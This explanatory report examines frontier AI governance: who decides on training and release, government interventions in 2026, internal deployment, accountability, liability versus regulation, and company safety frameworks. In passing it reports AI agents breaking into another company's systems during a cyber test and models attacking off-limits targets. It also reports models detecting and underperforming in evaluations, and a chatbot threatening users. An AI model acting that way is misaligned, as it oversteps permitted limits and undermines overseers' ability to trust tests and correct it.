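# Designing AI governance: decision authority, evidence and long-term accountability

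## What has to be decided about an advanced AI system, and who decides now

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that shape who may build an AI system, under what conditions it may operate, and who is accountable for its effects. Much of the current debate concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers with little supervision. Policy writers use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

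The first decision about such a model is whether to train it, which means using large amounts of computing power to turn data into a working model. Someone must then decide whether to let the company's own staff and systems use it, release it to customers, keep it running as evidence about its behaviour comes in, and eventually withdraw it. These are the decision points, and decision authority is the recognised power to permit, refuse, limit or stop a system at any of them. At the end of 2026, developers hold that authority almost everywhere.

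### One model's path to release

The development of Astra, a model that OpenAI prepared for release in the summer of 2026, is unusually well documented, though most of the documents come from OpenAI. No American statute required the company to ask anyone before it trained the model, and it stopped and restarted parts of the training on its own judgement. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI set new safety and security requirements and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted a large training run on 28 August, once they were in place.

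OpenAI also made the decision about internal use of its Astra model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The government's role was to be informed. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

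On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release, with advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers. The company cited its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. Those are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so outsiders cannot use the figures to check its decision.

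*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar general practice, in which the developer evaluates the risk and proceeds to release once it finds the risk acceptable. Some rules, including the European Union's, require the developer to give its reasons for proceeding in a report on the model, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

### When governments have stepped in

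The clearest exceptions come from the United States in June 2026. In one, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The model launched publicly in July. Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* cites a report, based on one unnamed source, that the Commerce Department had approved the launch after further government testing.

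Formally, OpenAI could have declined. The executive order that President Trump signed that month created a voluntary framework. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* explains that developers may offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Astra's release needed the government's approval as well as OpenAI's.

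The other exception concerned a model already in use. On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

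No such process existed. The request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department, and Gold describes companies as confused about which agency was in charge. The European Union's AI Act does give the European Commission powers to restrict or recall general-purpose models. But in the United States, according to a summary of Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, bills that would require evaluation before deployment, or ways to shut a dangerous system down, had not become law as of late November. The administration has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord's signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates for their internal controls.

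### Use inside the company

Both American interventions came when a model had already been released or was about to be. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine the earlier stage of internal deployment, which they define as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. At that stage the system is already doing real work, such as writing the company's code or analysing its experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed internally first, so a rule triggered by release takes effect only after a period of consequential use.

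That period may be riskier than what follows. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, built to comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs or direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. The July break-in began in a research setting, and OpenAI responded by pausing runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. A rule about customer releases does not cover such runs. A company that uses its best model to help build the next one is also setting the pace of its future releases where outsiders cannot see it.

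Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules, enacted or proposed in 2025, treat developers' internal use of their own models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most explicit. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and require a public transparency report when that happens. For internal use, they separately require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively", and to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks. Neither statute defines "extensively". A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody.

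On Kwon and Casper's reading, the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Nobody has tested that reading. Even if it holds, the detailed report on a model is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

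Timing is another problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be substantially different, but the company decides what counts as a material change and may have judged each step too small to report. The system may never have been "deployed" on any particular day. A regulator is also poorly placed to notice the changes. Customers, researchers and journalists reveal a good deal about a released model, but an official who wants documents about an internal one must first learn that it exists. Under New York's registration requirement, the state will learn who the large developers are but not which models they run.

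Kwon and Casper acknowledge that extending the rules to internal use is difficult because the same use of a model can be both research and routine operation, and a badly drawn line between them would burden legitimate research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers one way to avoid this problem, by tying reassessment to changes in the model's situation, such as access to additional tools or more computing power while running. But the developer still judges whether the change undermines its earlier case for safety.

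### Institutions and policy instruments

Better triggers would still need someone to apply them. Proposals for AI governance often conflate policy instruments, such as fines, with the institutions that enforce them. Enforcing a fine takes a body that can discover a breach, investigate it and make the company pay, with powers, duties, staff and a budget that outlast any one case.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that penalties under the Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will implement the Act and oversee the large developers. Legislators can easily set the size of a fine, but the office needs staff who can interpret an incident report that arrives within 72 hours and review companies' safety frameworks with the help of a new research centre at Binghamton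 University. A legislature can also raise the fine later while keeping the office and what its staff have learned.

The office seems to matter more than the fine, because the Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. Any deterrent effect probably depends on how likely the state is to find a violation and make it public. That likelihood is still unclear. The state says it may act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

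### What accountability means

An office that receives reports and can act on them comes close to what scholars of public administration mean by accountability. This report follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and vetoes to a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can report it to a parliament that can.

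Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out the same sequence of explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences.

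OpenAI's published account of Astra does not meet this definition. In it, an actor explains and justifies conduct in some detail. However, OpenAI chose whether to publish the account and what to include, and addressed it to the public. No particular body had the job of questioning the company about it or the power to act if the answers were poor. Bovens notes that transparency in general can supply a forum with information, but does not by itself involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

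Bovens's definition of accountability allows journalists as a forum and bad publicity as a consequence, and OpenAI faces plenty of both. Press scrutiny provides some accountability after a scandal but little in ordinary times, because a reporter cannot compel the company to hand over the test data behind its 91.5% refusal rate. The relationship would meet the definition if a statute obliged OpenAI to submit the same document, unchanged, to an office whose staff could demand that data and begin proceedings.

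### Why authority, evidence and accountability depend on each other

The Fable 5 order shows how difficult it is to use authority without adequate evidence. Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards, which exposed abilities that other public models already had. Anthropic is an interested party, and officials may have known more than they told it. But when an authority does not disclose its grounds, outsiders cannot judge whether its decision was sound.

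California has nearly the reverse problem. Its officials will receive quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or other agencies. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for verifying what the companies submit, and they describe no power to halt the use that a summary covers. An alarming summary would therefore change a company's conduct only if the company chose to act or some other body had the power to make it. Companies also have less reason to investigate a risk thoroughly when nobody can demand the underlying data.

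Accountability over time keeps both decision authority and evidence working properly. OpenAI's finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient was a forecast of how a great many people would use the model, and how the model would behave, long after launch. If nobody later compares the forecast with what happened, the people who made it lose little by being wrong, and evaluators never learn which of their tests predicted trouble. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. That is useful to know, but the company was assessing itself. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective but notes that people also act in anticipation of it. A developer that expects hard questions in five years has a reason to keep good records and test carefully now, provided it believes the forum will still be there to ask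 them.

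## Acting before deployment compared with adding rules afterwards

A government that wants developers to take care can impose requirements before release or make them pay for harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares these two ways of controlling accident risks. Safety regulation constrains what a company does before anyone is hurt, while liability lets injured people sue for damages. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Legislators can also wait and write new safety rules once a technology is in use.

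### Shavell's four determinants

In Shavell's analysis, the choice between regulation and liability depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm can pay for the damage, whether the company might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage when the company understands the risk better than officials do. AI developers usually have more information than officials. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests. Much of this information is not disclosed. But developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and nobody can yet give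 a reliable, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. This weakens the case for leaving precautions to developers, because a company cannot properly weigh a risk it cannot estimate.

The ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In an example with invented figures, a precaution costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $20 million, so the precaution is worth $80 million to society, twice what it costs. But the developer has only $2 billion of assets, so its expected liability falls from $20 million to $4 million, a saving of $16 million. A company that considers only its own costs will not spend $40 million to save $16 million. It would need assets of $5 billion before the saving covered the cost.

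Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, reduces the problem slightly. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole $20 million of expected liability, but that is only half of what the precaution costs. A regulator could require the precaution, and society would gain $40 million on balance, but the regulator would need to estimate the risk correctly. If the true chance of harm were 0.3% and the precaution cut it to 0.06%, the requirement would cost $40 million and prevent only $24 million of expected harm.

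The largest AI developers could pay for a $10 billion harm, but the worst harms people worry about are far larger. As a reference point for a catastrophe, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) cites an estimate that Covid-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. No company could pay damages on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit gives even a very rich developer too little reason to prevent such a harm. Compulsory insurance could give developers more reason to prevent it, if insurers were willing to cover harms that large.

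A developer may also avoid being sued at all. If the company in the example could pay in full, but its victims had only a 40% chance of suing successfully, it would expect to save $32 million by taking the precaution, again too little to justify it. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect this problem with AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user. The harm may also occur outside the country where the developer trained the model.

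Administrative costs are harder to compare. Liability requires lawyers, litigants' time and courts, but mostly after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have caused harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation. For frontier AI the difference may be small, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Staff who can understand these models are scarce, and a court would need expert help too.

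These factors favour liability for ordinary harms and regulation for catastrophic ones. When a customer-service chatbot gives a buyer bad advice, the buyer knows whom to sue and the company can pay. When a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may not know whom to sue and the company may be unable to pay. Shavell similarly concluded that, for accidents in general, liability should mainly control the typical tort, while direct constraints should apply to activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack perfect information and liability gives weakened incentives to take care.

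### The Collingridge dilemma

Shavell's comparison takes the activity and its risks largely as given. With a new technology, people's knowledge of the risks and their ability to change the technology both shift over time. David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

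A technology becomes harder to control once other things depend on it, because changing it means changing them too. General-purpose AI has already reached this stage in some sectors. Bengio and colleagues describe how a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and note that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the organisations that rely on them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But the more hospitals and banks rely on a model, the more reluctant a government will be to order its withdrawal.

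Legislation adds a further delay. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a legislature waits until a harm is apparent to begin work, the technology will have changed again by the time the law applies.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risks have tended to be harder to manage when their cause is newly identified, when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and when the technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined. General-purpose AI meets all three conditions.

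Collingridge thought that a technology's effects were mostly impossible to predict early in its life, so he advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct rather than having governments regulate everything early. For AI, that means preferring a limited release to a general one, and a model the developer can still switch off to one anyone can copy.

### Why irreversible harm favours early action

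Rules added after deployment cannot undo irreversible harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies. With current technology, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Deaths cannot be reversed either, and compensation is a poor substitute for preventing them.

Suppose that a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year, but there is a 2% chance that it contains a flaw that would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. If a year of testing would certainly find the flaw and allow the developer to fix it cheaply, testing before deployment would be the better choice, because it would prevent $2 billion of expected harm and cost $1 billion in lost benefits.

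If the developer could spot the harm after release and undo 90% of it, the expected loss from releasing immediately would fall to $200 million, and a year's wait would not be worthwhile. Waiting would also be a mistake if the harm were irreversible but the test found the flaw only 40% of the time, because testing would then prevent only $800 million of expected harm. The case for acting early therefore depends on how good the available tests are as well as how bad the harm could be.

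Current tests still leave substantial uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse in evaluations than in other contexts. A delay may still be useful if it gives developers time to build better tests or safeguards, or gives others time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

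### The case against early rules

A rule written early may regulate the wrong thing and remain in force after the mistake is clear. For example, several laws and proposals identify the riskiest AI models by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not capture. A legislature can amend the threshold, but by then companies have organised their compliance around it, and the amendment has to compete with other bills for legislative time.

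Companies also adapt to a rule in ways that can defeat its purpose. In the theoretical working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulation often moves harm to places where fewer people are watching. The paper offers little evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. For instance, strict requirements that applied only on release would give a developer a reason to keep its riskiest model for internal use.

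Early rules can also protect established companies from competition. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company with annual revenue of $2 billion would spend 2% of it on a $40 million testing programme, while a company with revenue of $200 million would spend 20%. The smaller company may leave the market or sell itself to a larger one. Established companies are also better placed to help write the technical standards, and may favour ones they already meet. Legislators can exempt small companies, as New York does in the RAISE Act, but the rule then does not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

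Delaying deployment also harms people. People already use AI in healthcare, scientific research and education, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week. If a better model would help doctors diagnose a disease earlier, a year's delay will cause some deaths, which are as irreversible as any the model might cause. Regulators may give these losses too little weight, because an official who approves a harmful product can expect an inquiry, while nobody can identify the patients a delayed product would have saved. Critics have long made the same complaint about the approval of new medicines.

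The most difficult objection to early rules is that some evidence appears only after release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. In another study, which sampled more than 300,000 interactions, models that had done well on medical benchmarks gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real clinical use. A regulator that relied on benchmark results before release could have missed both problems.

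These objections are strongest against detailed, permanent rules for products whose harms people can notice and correct. They are weaker where one failure could kill many people, because learning from experience would then mean waiting for that failure. Later rules can also be bad, particularly if a legislature writes them in the weeks after a disaster.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

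In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful policies if they act on limited evidence, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open how much evidence a government should require.

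Some politicians, investors and researchers want more evidence before governments act. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced models, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what older computer systems already pose. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took the more moderate position that "highly committal" policies, those that would be costly or hard to reverse, should meet a high standard of evidence.

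Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the best-known reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased towards some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some effects are also much easier to measure than others, and a record without accidents provides little evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

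Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which emphasised scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that the 2024 essay did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its authors. Readers should know about such interests, but an interest does not make an argument wrong, and many people who ask for evidence about AI have no stake in the companies. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because scientists had substantial evidence by 1965 that smoking caused disease, whereas the evidence for the most serious AI risks still consists partly of forecasts.

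Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which sets the procedures they must follow. Substantive rules include bans on releasing certain models, while process rules include duties to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one. California and New York have since enacted reporting laws.

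Mandatory records would also make liability work better. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down concerns about a product, since a court may later use the document against them. A company that knows little about its risks can therefore be safer in court than one that investigated them. Requiring every developer to document its risk assessments would reduce this advantage and give victims a better chance of proving negligence. An early documentation rule could thus address one of Shavell's main worries about liability, that injurers may escape suit.

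Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors restated their case in July 2025, this time listing several authors' company ties. The two sides now look much closer. The group acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which aims to summarise points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for governments to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

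The remaining disagreement is about restrictions, and therefore about who bears the burden of proof. Either officials must show that a model is dangerous before they restrict it, or the developer must show that it is safe enough before it proceeds. The distinction between process and substance does not settle this, and it is less sharp in practice because a compulsory outside assessment that takes three months delays a release as much as a three-month ban.

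### If-then commitments as a middle course

An if-then commitment is meant to settle a developer's response before the evidence is available. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, as several have in their safety frameworks, or a regulator can impose them.

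The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example about chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The example assumes that this person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can give such advice, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting the advice. The developer must also protect the weights well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

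People who disagree about the future can accept this arrangement. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards then too, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. Developers also know from the commitment what to prepare, so a company that expects to reach the trigger in two years can start hiring security staff now.

Measuring the trigger is difficult. It would be unacceptable to test it directly by giving novices a model and seeing whether they could build a weapon. Researchers can instead ask participants to do similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but these studies are slow and expensive. Most tests are simpler, such as biology questions that a model would need to answer correctly to be a useful adviser. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the trigger, but a good score does not show that the model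 has reached it. The primer's solution is to leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when a model seems to be getting close.

There is some evidence that if-then commitments change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI similarly paused some internal work on Astra. In these cases uncertainty led to more caution, as advocates of early action would want. But OpenAI alone then judged whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. An if-then commitment is much weaker if it fixes the trigger in advance but leaves the response to the developer's later judgement.

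Developers can also reinterpret a trigger once they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if a model appeared to deceive people or pretend to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done such things, or come close, and that development has continued. Nobody actually made these commitments, so this is not evidence of broken promises, and some of the imagined triggers may have been poor measures of danger. But it suggests that a warning sign can seem less alarming when it appears gradually and the product is selling well.

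Competition adds to this pressure. The primer suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a competitor without similar commitments is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company acting alone, but it makes the commitment least reliable when developers are racing, which is when the commitment matters most. The primer therefore argues that voluntary commitments will not be enough, and that regulation and probably international coordination must follow. In 2024 it suggested that practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years. Those two years have passed, and the American bills on pre-deployment evaluation are still not law.

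Waiting for perfect tests would bring back the original dilemma. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should introduce risk management practices early and improve them through use, much as they do with their products. A government could do the same by enacting a trigger and a required response, authorizing a named body to decide whether a model has met the trigger, and setting a date for revising both. It would then not have to start legislating in the middle of a crisis. This approach would not help with dangers that nobody foresaw, or with harms that build up through many small incidents without crossing a clear line. Those still require monitoring and later correction.

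### What each timing does well and badly

| Timing | What it does well | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions before deployment | Can prevent irreversible harm and harm too large for a company to pay for | Relies on imperfect tests; can fix mistakes in place, favour large companies and delay benefits |
| Reporting duties before and after deployment | Produce evidence for regulators, researchers and courts at fairly low cost | Do not stop a dangerous system unless someone has the power to act on the reports |
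| If-then commitments | Settle the response early while postponing most of the cost until a capability appears | Depend on measuring the trigger; miss unforeseen and gradual harms; weak if the developer judges its own compliance |
| Liability after harm | Leaves precautions to the company, which often knows most, and compensates victims | Gives too little incentive when the company cannot pay or is likely to escape suit |
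| New rules once a system is in use | Draw on experience of actual harms and benefits | Arrive slowly, after people have come to depend on the system, and cannot undo irreversible harm |

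## Decision authority inside the company

Until governments settle when to intervene, the people who decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release mostly work for the company that built it. Companies describe how they decide in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. It also assigns the release decision to particular people, and how well it restrains the company depends largely on whether any of them can stop the chief executive.

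### One release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. In each area the company sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses). A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases either kind of model, and must also have them while it develops a Critical one.

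Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds they chose in advance. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the tests are inconclusive, the company can commission slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.

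The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reviews a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

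The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice or decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A chair who opposed several launches could lose the post within a year without anyone breaking a rule.

The last check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch, so the launch goes ahead unless the directors learn of a problem and act in time.

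Astra entered this process in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But on 18 August it was still preparing another version while it held back its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so it had not finished writing the standard it would have to meet before restarting.

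A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. This record would help anyone checking the decision later. The document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who makes the decision, so it does not change who has that authority.

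OpenAI may have weakened the staff work that these decisions depend on. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could bring safety checks closer to the engineers who build the models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to argue that a model is not ready.

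### How Anthropic decides

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

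Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans may go ahead. They share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that appoints some of the directors. The directors ordinarily receive the report after the chief executive has approved it.

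The exception concerns the marginal risk argument, that a model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives them a veto when the company uses its competitors' conduct to justify its own. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how the policy applies, so probably decides whether the argument's role was major enough to require approval from the board and the Trust.

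A related clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause does not require the board's approval.

Anthropic gives its employees more information than OpenAI does. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, while OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether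 its decisions were sound. Neither the employees nor the reviewer can overrule management, but they make it harder to conceal a bad decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints | Internal experts and staff reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must approve beforehand | Nobody | The board and the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
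| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board, through its general authority over the chief executive |
| Who changes the rules | The leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

### Outside the management: a trust, a foundation and an oversight board

A board can replace a chief executive, so whoever chooses the directors has some influence over every decision the company makes. In most companies shareholders choose them, and shareholders usually want products to reach the market. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some of this power to people without that interest. Anthropic says the Trust has five members, who have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove a growing share of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside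 counsel, explained that the Trust would eventually elect a majority. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which has seven members according to Anthropic.

Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a particular release. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they would normally have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust more immediate powers. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. A critical review could embarrass management before a launch but could not prevent the launch.

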